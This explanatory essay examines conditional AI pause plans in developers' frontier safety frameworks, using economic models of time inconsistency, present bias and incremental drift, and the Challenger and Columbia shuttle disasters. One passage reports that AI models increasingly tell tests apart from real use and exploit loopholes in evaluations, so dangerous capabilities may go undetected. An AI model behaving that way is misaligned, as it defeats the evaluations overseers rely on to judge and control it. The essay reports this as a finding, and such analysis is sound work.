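# Time inconsistency and precommitment in conditional AI pause plans

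## What a conditional pause plan contains

A conditional pause plan is a plan to stop some AI development or deployment if specified evidence appears. Companies that build the most capable AI systems began to publish such plans in late 2023, usually inside longer documents on how they intend to handle catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a fairly plain conditional pause plan until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. While training a new model, the company was to compare it with a model that already required ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security, a stricter level meant to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that the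 standard was sufficient. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change the wording of these documents, quotes the text.

Anthropic's sentence covers monitoring for a certain kind of evidence, the level of evidence at which the company has promised to act, what stops at that point, and the condition for starting again. It leaves out who decides whether a model has reached the threshold and who may change the sentence.

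### Taking a plan apart

Holden Karnofsky worked on the first such plans in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, he analyzed a fuller example. He calls the general form an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are.

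The threshold in his example, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He defines some of the terms in notes. The person has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The coaching counts if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He does not specify how much damage makes a weapon "catastrophically damaging", which is a problem because that determines which weapons the plan covers.

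Nobody can test for this ability directly. The direct test would be to recruit novices, give half of them the model and see who builds a weapon. So developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do in a dangerous field when skilled people try hard to get it to perform. Karnofsky sets out several kinds, each cheaper and further from the real thing than the one before:

- Volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. This is slow and expensive.
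- A human expert plays the part of the future model and advises novices over a chat line. The transcripts show where novices need help, and testers turn them into questions for real models.
- The model answers written questions in chemistry and biology. In 2024 this was the usual method.

The written questions are deliberately easier than coaching someone to make a weapon, so a model that fails them probably could not do it. Passing is only weak evidence that a model could, because plenty of people who can pass a biology exam could not run a weapons project. As models improve, fewer of them fail, so the questions rule out fewer models.

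Testers can also err in both directions. They may miss an ability if they prompt the model badly or deny it tools that a real user would have, and they may credit the model with an ability it lacks if it has memorised similar questions. To avoid missing abilities, Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to draw the best possible performance out of the model. He also suggests a buffer, because tests that are easier than the real task can show only that a model is reasonably far from the tripwire. With a buffer, the developer acts when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. This leads to more false alarms, in which a model reaches the threshold although the danger is low.

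Testing has not become easier since he wrote. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In 2024 Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close to his tripwire, but within about a year some developers could no longer be sure of this.

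In Karnofsky's example, what a developer must stop doing depends on the protections it can provide. It may deploy a model with the tripwire ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who has the weights can remove the protections. Karnofsky notes that a developer unable to meet these conditions would likely have to pause further development once warning signs appear.

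Stopping deployment and stopping development are very different promises. Under OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, the company could release a model that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one that it rated "high" or lower. A "high" model would therefore stay inside the company while work on it continued. This protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about theft, or about a model that is itself hard to control.

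Work resumes when the safeguards are ready, but the plans are vague about what counts as ready. Karnofsky suggests that a red team should certify the safeguards only after trying and failing to break them. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no company that commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them. A company that has paused would have to judge for itself, under commercial pressure, whether its safeguards had become good enough.

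The company's own executives usually make that judgement. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although a board committee can reverse them. In the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues read, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves it to its board or the board's risk committee.

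The company also controls changes to its plan. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting a separate trust, and no outsider has a veto. In an early version, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. *Silent Revision* compares this with a later passage in which the company promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Some plans also contain an escape clause, a condition under which the developer need not keep the commitment. Karnofsky recommends one for early, voluntary plans, so that a company may drop its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models.

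### Why a condition and not an immediate stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at between 10% and 90% if developers built powerful AI soon and without changing course. He wrote that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views. Since not everyone does, he feared a partial pause. Some countries might adopt rules while others did not, or a ban on large training runs might leave chips and algorithms improving, so that progress would leap ahead when the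 ban ended.

He thought a conditional pause could bring in people who would never sign the open letter. Some of them consider the risks far-fetched. Others think the risks are real but that researchers will solve them in time, partly by studying stronger models. Still others worry more about the United States falling behind. Without giving up anything today, all of them could accept that if a model turned out to be able to do some specific terrible thing, its developer should stop until it had protections.

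A sceptic may sign a conditional pause plan because he expects the condition never to be met, and a worried person because she expects it to be met soon. If the evidence arrives, the sceptic will be committed to a pause he did not expect. Karnofsky raises a different worry, that governments may treat company plans as sufficient and do nothing more. An immediate pause is also easier to explain and offers fewer ways to cheat. One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause. If so, the compromise may have given away too much. Another asked whether Karnofsky's own interests had shaped his view. At the top of the post, he had disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

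In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He hoped that companies would try out if-then commitments for a year or two, that industry standards and outside audits would follow, and that governments would then, perhaps as soon as two years on, turn the commitments that had proved workable into law.

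Part of this has happened. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a safety framework. But the California law holds each company to the framework it wrote itself, so a vague framework is hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues also point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

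### What developers have promised about halting

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models of the day publishes its thresholds, evaluations and promised responses. Companies use their own names for it, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so. When Stelling and colleagues checked, signatories including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had not published one, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

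Most frameworks cover a handful of dangers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the three that the main frontier companies track are cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research.

A company can have a framework without having a pause plan. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%. One criterion is whether the company has a policy to pause development when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. The highest score on it was 50%, which means a structured approach with important gaps, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received it. Five companies scored 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver scored 10%, and Cohere scored zero.

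Even these figures flatter the companies a little, because the criterion gives credit for pausing development "and/or" deployment. Among the four leaders, three speak of development itself:

- OpenAI commits to halt further development at its "critical" level of capability.
- Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models. The score is for the version of May 2025, and the company removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.
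- Meta commits to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model can already do the same, the condition may never apply.

xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which is about a system already running. So of twelve companies with a framework, three had made a reasonably clear promise to stop building, and one of those has since withdrawn it in that form. The scores measure documents, not conduct. A company might well pause without having promised to, and it might also break a promise that scored well.

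### Rule and discretion

The frameworks contain many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues score lower than a plain "will". The choice between these wordings is a choice between discretion and a rule, and it is much older than AI. Hikers who agree at breakfast to turn back at two o'clock, wherever they are, so that they are off the mountain before dark, have adopted a rule that fixes their action in advance. If they agree instead to decide at two o'clock, they have kept their discretion and will choose whatever seems best at the time.

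Suppose hikers have a rule to turn back at two o'clock, and at two the sky is clear and the summit is twenty minutes away. If they can use their discretion, they will probably go on, and on most days they will be fine. They know more than they did at breakfast because they can see the weather. But they also want the summit more, and each further twenty minutes will look as reasonable as the last. The rule protects them from that, but on a fine day it also makes them turn back unnecessarily.

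A developer whose model has just reached a threshold may no longer want to pause, with money at stake and rivals to worry about. It may have learned something since it made the plan, for example that the test was a poor one. Or it may have learned nothing new and find the pause less attractive now that it is due, which economists call time inconsistency. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two cases apart, and the developer will have a strong incentive to say it has learned something.

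Any conditional pause plan raises the questions of whether the people who made it will carry it out when the evidence arrives, and whether they should if it seems to them by then to be a mistake.

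## Why a planned pause can look wrong when the threshold is reached

Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would find it worth paying for dams and levees once people lived there. It can announce that it will never build them, and if people believed the announcement, they would build somewhere else. But they can predict that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build on the plain anyway, and the government builds the dams.

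*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of building on a flood plain to show that a government will sometimes drop a plan that was the best one available when it was made. The government is right to protect houses once they exist, and the builders are right to expect protection. Yet the result is houses on a flood plain and a bill for dams, which the government wanted to avoid.

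This surprised economists. Fischer, who reviewed the debate over monetary rules in 1988, notes that until 1977 discretion seemed to have the stronger case. A government with discretion could always adopt a desirable policy, so a rule appeared to add nothing. People who favoured rules had mostly argued that governments know too little about the effects of their policies. Kydland and Prescott assumed instead that everyone agrees on the goal and that officials know the size and timing of every effect. They argued that discretion still does harm, because economic planning is not "a game against nature". The weather on a mountain doesn't depend on whether the hikers will really turn back at two o'clock, but house builders guess whether the government will really refuse them a dam, and they act on that guess before the government has to decide.

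Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given everything people have already done, with later policies chosen in the same way. Two periods are enough to show the trouble. Let S be how well things turn out for society, x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second period, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. If the government chooses π₂ in advance, part of its effect on S comes through x₁, because people act in the first period on what they expect in the second. That part is

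(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, both directly and through x₂).

By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a government that chooses again leaves this product out. Its new choice matches the original plan only if the product is zero, which means either that people did not respond to the coming policy or that their response made no difference.

A planned pause can look wrong when the threshold is reached even to an official who weighs the whole future correctly. She leaves out the expectations other people had already formed about her decision, and what they did because of them.

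The paper's other short example, patents, is closer to a pause plan. If people believe the government will refuse to protect houses on the flood plain, they don't build there, and the government never has to refuse anyone. But the government does have to honour patents. Inventors spend money in the hope of a monopoly, and once the invention exists, the efficient thing is to let everybody copy it. A developer that promises to pause also benefits from the promise first and has to keep it later, if a model reaches the threshold.

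Making a pause conditional doesn't remove the time inconsistency problem. *Rules vs. Discretion* (St. Louis Fed, 2003) explains that a rule can direct policymakers to respond to different circumstances in ways fixed beforehand. Kydland and Prescott add in a note that their argument also holds under uncertainty if one treats each decision as a function of what the planner will observe. "Stop if a model passes this test" is such a function. A plan can therefore name the right evidence and the right response, and its maker may still want to drop it when that evidence appears.

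### A pause plan in numbers

Take a developer that plans to pause if one of its models reaches a certain threshold. The numbers are invented. Being believed is worth 7 to the developer, because rivals reciprocate with plans of their own, and regulators and staff trust it. There is an even chance that a model reaches the threshold. The pause would then cost 10 in lost sales and lost ground, and yield 6 in safety. In advance, the plan is worth

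7 + 0.5 × (6 − 10) = 5,

so the developer is right to make it.

When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already gained the 7, because rivals, regulators and staff have acted. Pausing now would lose it 10 and gain it 6. Pausing is therefore worth −4 and continuing is worth 0, so the developer continues. Nothing has surprised the developer, which knew from the start that the chance of reaching the threshold was one in two and how much it would lose by pausing.

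If the others can predict this, they never give the developer the 7. The table shows the average value to the developer before anyone knows whether a model will reach the threshold.

| | Developer would pause | Developer would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Others expect a pause | 5 | 7 |
| Others expect no pause | −2 | 0 |

Whatever the others expect, the developer does better by 2 if it would continue. Its best outcome is for the others to expect a pause that it will not carry out. The others can see this from the table, so they expect no pause and the developer ends up with 0, although 5 was available. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, describes the same problem for governments, where even a benevolent government gains by misleading people about its future policy, but rational people are not misled.

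At the threshold, the case for continuing will sound reasonable because every step in it is true. Kydland and Prescott described a similar argument from the energy debates of the 1970s. Some people wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies and argued, correctly, that this could not affect past decisions. But investors who expected such measures were already putting less money into new oil. Similarly, a developer can correctly say that pausing today will not change what its rivals did last year.

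The problem arises only when the developer would lose more than it gained by pausing once the threshold was reached, but a believable promise to pause would be worth enough to make up the difference. If the pause yielded 11 in safety, the developer would want to pause when the threshold was reached and would need no promise. If being believed were worth less than 2, the plan would not be worth making, even for a developer certain to keep it.

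The example also assumes that the whole 7 arrives before the threshold. If rivals, regulators and staff could withdraw more than 4 of it after a broken promise, the developer would pause, which is how reputation and penalties correct the time inconsistency.

### What a promise to pause buys

Whether any of this applies to AI companies depends mostly on two conditions that Stokey gives for the problem. People's expectations about future policy must shape what they do now, and what they do now must affect others.

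Safeguards at one AI company protect people outside it, but it is harder to show that a developer's promise to pause later changes anyone's behavior today. In announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top" in which other companies introduced similar ones. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the principles behind such frameworks helped inform early AI policy.

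This is Anthropic's account of its own success, and the order of events does not prove that one caused the other. More importantly, the other companies could have copied the framework's thresholds and evaluations without expecting Anthropic ever to pause. Only three companies, including Anthropic, had made a reasonably clear promise to stop building. So the framework may have been valuable to Anthropic, and the promise to pause much less so.

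The promise may have had more effect inside the company. Anthropic wanted its policy to compel its staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model, and it credits the policy with the development of better methods for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons. But an engineer who expects the launch to go ahead whether or not the safeguards are ready has less reason to finish them quickly.

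When Anthropic gave up some of its commitments in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how much the company had benefited from people's reactions to them. The question matters because a promise to pause may have led people to take jobs at the company or officials to hold back from regulating. In that case, the company has already benefited, and those people can't easily reverse their decisions. If nobody relied on the promise, the developer gained nothing from it, and few people lose anything when it is dropped.

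### Impatience, new managers and costs that fall on others

A developer can go back on a pause plan for reasons that have nothing to do with what others expected.

A company may call off a pause it planned because its managers are impatient. Suppose they count anything that happens now at full value and anything that happens later at 0.6 of its value, no matter how much later. Economists call this present bias. If a pause brings a loss of 10 when it starts and a gain of 14 afterwards, the managers value it in advance at 0.6 × 14 − 0.6 × 10 = 2.4, so they plan it. When the pause is due to start, the loss counts in full and the pause is worth 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6, so they call it off.

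The reversal comes from the special weight the managers put on the present, and discounting at a steady rate would not produce it. If they discounted by 40% for every period of delay, a pause one period away would be worth 0.36 × 14 − 0.6 × 10 = −0.96. They would never have planned the pause, and they would still oppose it when the threshold was reached.

Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) studies consumers with preferences of this kind. They have a motive to constrain their own future choices, and in the model they can do so by holding an asset that they must begin to sell one period before they receive the money. The delay keeps them from spending that money on impulse. It is less clear whether a company's board discounts in this way, although a funding round next month could easily have a similar effect on it.

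Impatience can lead someone to abandon a plan even when there are no rivals or regulators, as when a person living alone breaks a diet. The managers in the earlier example drop the pause even if they care about next year exactly as much as today, because part of the plan's value came from what other people expected.

A planned pause may also look wrong because someone new is in charge. A founder who values the safety from a pause at 12 will give up 10 for it. A successor who values it at 6 will not, though neither has changed her mind. Kydland and Prescott distinguish this from their own argument, treating it as an older problem about generations with different preferences. The prospect of such a successor can still harm the founder. Stokey models a country whose government switches at random between a farsighted type and a myopic one. Because the public adjusts to the possibility of the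 myopic type, the farsighted government has to distort its own policy to compensate. Likewise, a chief executive who would certainly pause will get less credit for saying so if outsiders think her successor would not.

In a real case, it can be hard to tell whether a plan changed because different people were deciding or because the same people changed their minds. Mowshowitz points out that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's changes, was not at the company when it made the commitments. But Karnofsky had worked on the first such plans. He now maintains that the strategy of specific commitments was an error, so he at least claims to have learned something.

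Finally, the people who decide may never have been exposed to the harm that the pause was meant to prevent. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how fast to scale up a risky technology. The firm's payoff is a distorted copy of society's, in which harms count for less or gains count for more. Mathematically, it is an increasing convex function of society's payoff that maps zero to zero.

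Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing a new model is worth 10 to society if the model is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, but 16 and −4 to the firm. If the model has a 60% chance of being dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 to society and 0.4 × 16 − 0.6 × 4 = 4 to the firm. Given the same evidence, the firm would have preferred to release the model on any date. If it promised to pause, it did so because it expected to benefit from making the promise, or because somebody else wrote the promise.

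Stokey suspects that many of the biggest blunders in government policy come from incompetence or special-interest pressure rather than from the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. There is no obvious reason why AI companies should be different. Kydland and Prescott's argument shows that even a well-meaning developer can abandon a pause plan, but a developer that abandons one may not have meant well.

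### Telling a broken plan from a corrected one

All four of these reversals can happen without anyone learning anything new. But a developer may also learn something that justifies changing a plan made two years earlier. The test is whether the original planner would still have wanted the pause if she had known, on the day she made the plan, everything the developer knows now. If she would, nothing the developer has learned justifies dropping the pause. If she wouldn't, the developer has good reason to change the plan.

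She answers on the day of the plan, before anybody has reacted to it, and that timing matters. If she answered at the threshold, when the developer already had the trust of rivals and regulators, she would see the same −4 as the developer and would also continue. On the day of the plan, the developer has yet to gain that trust, which is worth 7. Even if she knows for certain that a model will reach the threshold, the promise is worth 7 + 6 − 10 = 3, and she still wants it. The impatient managers, asked in advance, still value their pause at 2.4, and the founder still prefers 12 to 10.

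A firm that never bore the harm to society may have promised a pause only for appearances. If so, it didn't want one when it made the plan and doesn't want one now, so it should not get credit for learning. The planner to ask is whoever did want the pause, perhaps a regulator or the company's own safety staff.

Economists sometimes draw the line elsewhere. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a regulator's policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, she has no better way to carry on. By better they mean at least as good under everything the firm might know or want, and strictly better in some case. They describe three ways in which a policy can fail this standard:

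- The firm knows that the regulator cannot commit herself, so it speeds up or slows down to influence what she does next.
- The regulator loses her incentive to follow through as the technology reaches a higher level.
- She chose the policy partly because it works well in some situation, and she later finds that this situation is impossible.

In the last case, she has learned that the situation can never arise. The original planner would have dropped the policy too if she had known this. So a plan can fail their definition for a good reason, and "time-inconsistent" in a formal model is not always a criticism of the person who changes course.

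### "A rival has caught up"

A developer that reaches its threshold may say that it can't pause because others would overtake it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's version of this argument. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

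A developer may have a sound reason to reject a planned pause when the threshold is reached. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how to pace AI development, a useful pause must begin before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that follows, and finish within the developer's lead. A developer with a long lead may have many such pauses to choose from, but if the shortest pause that protects the later work is longer than the lead, there are none.

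A close rival lowers the safety that a pause yields, because the rival may build the dangerous model anyway. In the numbers used above, if the yield falls from 6 to 1, the promise is worth 7 + 1 − 10 = −2, and the original planner would not have made it for this case. If the yield falls only to 4, the promise is still worth 1, and she would want the developer to pause in spite of the rival. Whether a rival's catching up justifies abandoning the pause therefore depends on how much of the pause's value the rival has destroyed.

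The case for abandoning a pause because of a rival also depends on whether the planner expected that rival. If she expected close competition and promised to pause regardless, the rival's presence gives her no new reason to abandon the pause. Plan-makers certainly foresaw this possibility, and Karnofsky's escape clause was written for it. A developer that uses such a clause is carrying out its plan. If a plan has no such clause, its maker may have overlooked rivals, or she may have left the clause out so that people would take the promise more seriously. In the second case, she meant the pause to apply even with a close rival.

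Meta's threshold depends on what its rivals can do, because a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to meet it. This wording avoids a broken promise, but Stelling and colleagues object that it defines risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by absolute harm. Nobody has much reason to reciprocate a promise that lapses whenever developers catch up with one another, so the 7 shrinks as well.

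### "The test measured the wrong thing"

Suppose a model passes the test meant to trigger the pause, and the developer then finds that the model had memorised similar questions and can't do the dangerous task. A pause would add no safety. A promise to pause in such a case would have been worth 7 + 0 − 10 = −3, so the original planner would not want a pause over this result.

But she would still want a pause when a model really can do the task. She has learned only that the test was bad, so she would replace it with a better one and keep the same pause. A developer that removes the pause along with the test goes further than its discovery justifies.

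Often the developer's discovery is less definite. Anthropic reports that its pre-set capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

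Whether the planner would still want a pause after hearing that depends on what she wanted the test to show. If she meant to stop only on proof of danger, she would let the work continue, because she has no proof. If she meant to stop once the developer could no longer show that the model was safe, her condition has been met. Karnofsky's buffer belongs to the second, more cautious kind of plan. It allows from the start for a pass being weak evidence, so a developer that adopted it could not later treat that weakness as new information. Anthropic says that in ambiguous cases it took the precautionary side and put the relevant safeguards in place. This cost much less than a pause would have, and Anthropic itself describes the cost as reasonable.

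A developer also gains by finding fault with its test, which saves it 4 in the example. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its new policy partly by saying that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive can affect how a company interprets its results as well as how it acts on them, and the planner may not be told "everything now known" if the people who know it have reason to leave some of it out.

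When a developer drops a test, outsiders can at least check whether it sets a new one and keeps the pause tied to it. This is imperfect evidence, because a better test may not exist yet. Anthropic says the science of evaluating models is not developed enough to give conclusive answers, so even a developer acting in good faith could lack a better test for some time.

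## How small steps carry a developer past a threshold

The developer in the numerical example knew that its model had reached the threshold and chose to continue. A developer can also pass a threshold without making that choice. It approves a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and ends up with one that would have triggered a pause under its original plan.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man in a similar position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the case. The man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try every setting before returning to his current one and deciding whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000,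 but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

Every week he would rather move up, because he gets the money and feels no worse. If he moves up every week, he ends up with $10 million and in agony, and he would give back all the money to be at 0 again. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive, and they can't be used to rank the options from best to worst. His preferences stay the same from the first week to the last, unlike those of the impatient managers, who changed their minds when the cost came near.

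According to the encyclopedia, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman trace the self-torturer's trouble to a vague goal. He wants to avoid extreme pain, but no single step takes him from acceptable pain to extreme pain. Writing a good book is similar. On many days the writer would rather do something else, and skipping any one of those days won't prevent the book, but skipping all of them will.

"Don't build a catastrophically dangerous model" is also a vague goal. A threshold makes it precise, but the exact choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. The self-torturer could resolve to stop at 200, but he couldn't explain why 201 would be much worse. A developer whose model has barely passed a test is in the same position.

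### Can every step be worth its cost?

If the gain from every step were larger than the full harm it caused, the total gain would be larger than the total harm, and the self-torturer would have no reason to regret taking all thousand steps. If he would give up the $10 million he received to undo them, they harmed him by more than $10 million in total, so the average harm per step was greater than the $10,000 he received for it. At least some of the steps were therefore mistakes, although he may not know which.

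Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If the man feels nothing at 0, and every setting feels the same as the one before, he feels nothing at 1,000. So some step must change how he feels, perhaps only by raising the chance of slight discomfort at any moment from 18% to 19%. He might still not notice a difference between neighbouring settings, for example because his memory of one blends into the other.

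Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that someone who thinks $10,000 outweighs each of these small costs is ignoring the costs. When people compare options that differ in two respects, they often ignore the respect in which the options look similar and choose based on the other. An 18% chance of discomfort looks much like a 19% chance, while $110,000 looks clearly better than $100,000, so people choose the larger sum. The man ignores the pain in every comparison until he compares 1,000 with 0, when he chooses based on the pain alone. The psychologist Amos Tversky led experimental subjects into circular preferences of this kind by showing them series of options in which neighbours differed very little in the most important respect.

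This argument depends on measuring pain and money on one scale, and Quinn thought the man's preferences were natural, though circular. But a developer that claims the benefits of each release outweigh its risks has already put them on one scale. If its reasoning leads to an outcome it would not have chosen, it has left out a cost, failed to measure one, reset its baseline along the way, or made stopping harder as it went on.

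### Twenty steps and ten releases

Suppose a developer makes twenty releases, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all twenty without a catastrophe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the total risk is about 33%. A manager who would never approve a 33% risk all at once may still approve each of the twenty releases.

The benefits of the releases also add up, so the 33% total risk does not prove that any approval was wrong. If each release was worth a 2% risk, all twenty together were worth the 33%. The total lets the manager check whether she believes that. If she doesn't, 2% was too much for at least one release.

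The total also depends on what the 2% means. If it is the chance that the whole technology is dangerous, and the first release would reveal this, then later releases add almost nothing and the total stays near 2%. A developer that relies on this has to explain why its past releases are good evidence about the next one, which may be more capable.

Risk can also grow from one release to the next. If a reviewer compares each release only with the one before and accepts it because it is only 5% riskier, the tenth will be about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) as risky as the starting point, and none of the reviewer's comparisons will show that 63% increase.

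### Procrastination and obedience

The economist George Akerlof argued in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) that sensible, well-informed people can make small mistakes that add up to a large one. His first example was from his time living in India, when a friend, Joseph Stiglitz, left a box of clothes with him to send to the United States. Akerlof thought sending it would take a full day's work, and every morning for over eight months he decided to send it the next day. Eventually another friend, who was going home, took the box.

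Suppose the day's work of sending the box is a loss of 100 to Akerlof, each day without the clothes is a loss of 1, and work feels 5% worse if he must do it today. Sending the box today then feels like a loss of 105, while sending it tomorrow feels like a loss of 101 (100 for the work and 1 for the delay), so he waits. He faces the same choice the next morning. Each postponement loses only 1, but after 240 days he has lost 240 by putting off a loss of 100.

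A developer that plans to finish its safeguards "after the next release" can repeat that plan at every release. This postpones the work indefinitely without the developer ever having to defend a decision to cancel it.

Akerlof used the same idea to explain obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner in another room, with a stronger shock for each mistake. *Obedience to Authority* (2017) describes the machine's thirty switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15 volts. The second switch doubles the first shock, but the thirtieth is only about 3% stronger than the twenty-ninth. Akerlof argued that people dislike disobeying, and that they mainly notice how far an action departs from their previous one. If the steps are the right size, a leader can take people to levels they would have refused at the start.

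Milgram's volunteers also found it harder to stop as they went on, since a man who refused to give a 300-volt shock had to explain to himself why he had given one of 285. A company faces the same difficulty, and each release also brings customers and revenue that a later pause would put at risk.

Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, objected that economists don't need this psychology, because rational people also make mistakes when information is hard to get. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A developer that drifts because it lacks information about the total risk can be given that information, but one that drifts because immediate losses always seem larger may know the total risk and still wait.

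### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seal's rubber rings, called O-rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how the agency made "a gradual slide into disaster" through decisions that made sense to the people who took them. She calls this process the normalization of deviance.

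The shuttle's designers had not expected any erosion, so the joint violated its specifications when erosion first appeared. Engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, identifies that first decision as the turning point. Afterwards, engineers took erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. When worse erosion appeared without a disaster, they added it to their experience of what the joint could survive. The board compares this growing body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

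According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings. It had once given the joint its highest risk rating but later lowered it, and a month before the accident it closed the problem in its reporting system.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, and hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. This was a strong warning, but engineers reasoned that the erosion of the first ring was within their experience, that the second ring was intact and that such cold was unlikely to return. They put off getting better data on temperature. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, when cold was again a concern, they had no test results showing how it affected the erosion.

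NASA halted shuttle flights, sometimes for months, when it found clear dangers such as a cracked fuel duct. Erosion was harder to judge because a flight with damage was often followed by several without it. The agency would not delay its schedule to thoroughly analyze a problem that the shuttle seemed to survive. Its review panels depended on the engineering groups for information, so they approved what those groups had already accepted.

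The shuttle had flown 24 times without a failure before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would happen about 62% of the time, and with a 4% chance, about 38% of the time. NASA's successes were some evidence of safety, but not enough to show that the risk was small. The board adds that engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings but never understood why, so they had no good reason to expect the next flight to resemble the others.

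The 2003 Columbia accident had a similar history. Foam from the fuel tank had been hitting shuttles for years. After an especially large piece struck in October 2002, managers set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's. A foam strike on that flight destroyed Columbia. Like Akerlof with his box, the managers had always meant to act but kept putting it off.

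AI developers also face ambiguous results, pressure to keep a schedule and a growing number of releases without a catastrophe, but they can learn less from each release. NASA could inspect the joints after a flight and measure the damage, while the developer of a model that hasn't yet helped anyone build a weapon may have no evidence of how close anyone came.

### Marginal risk

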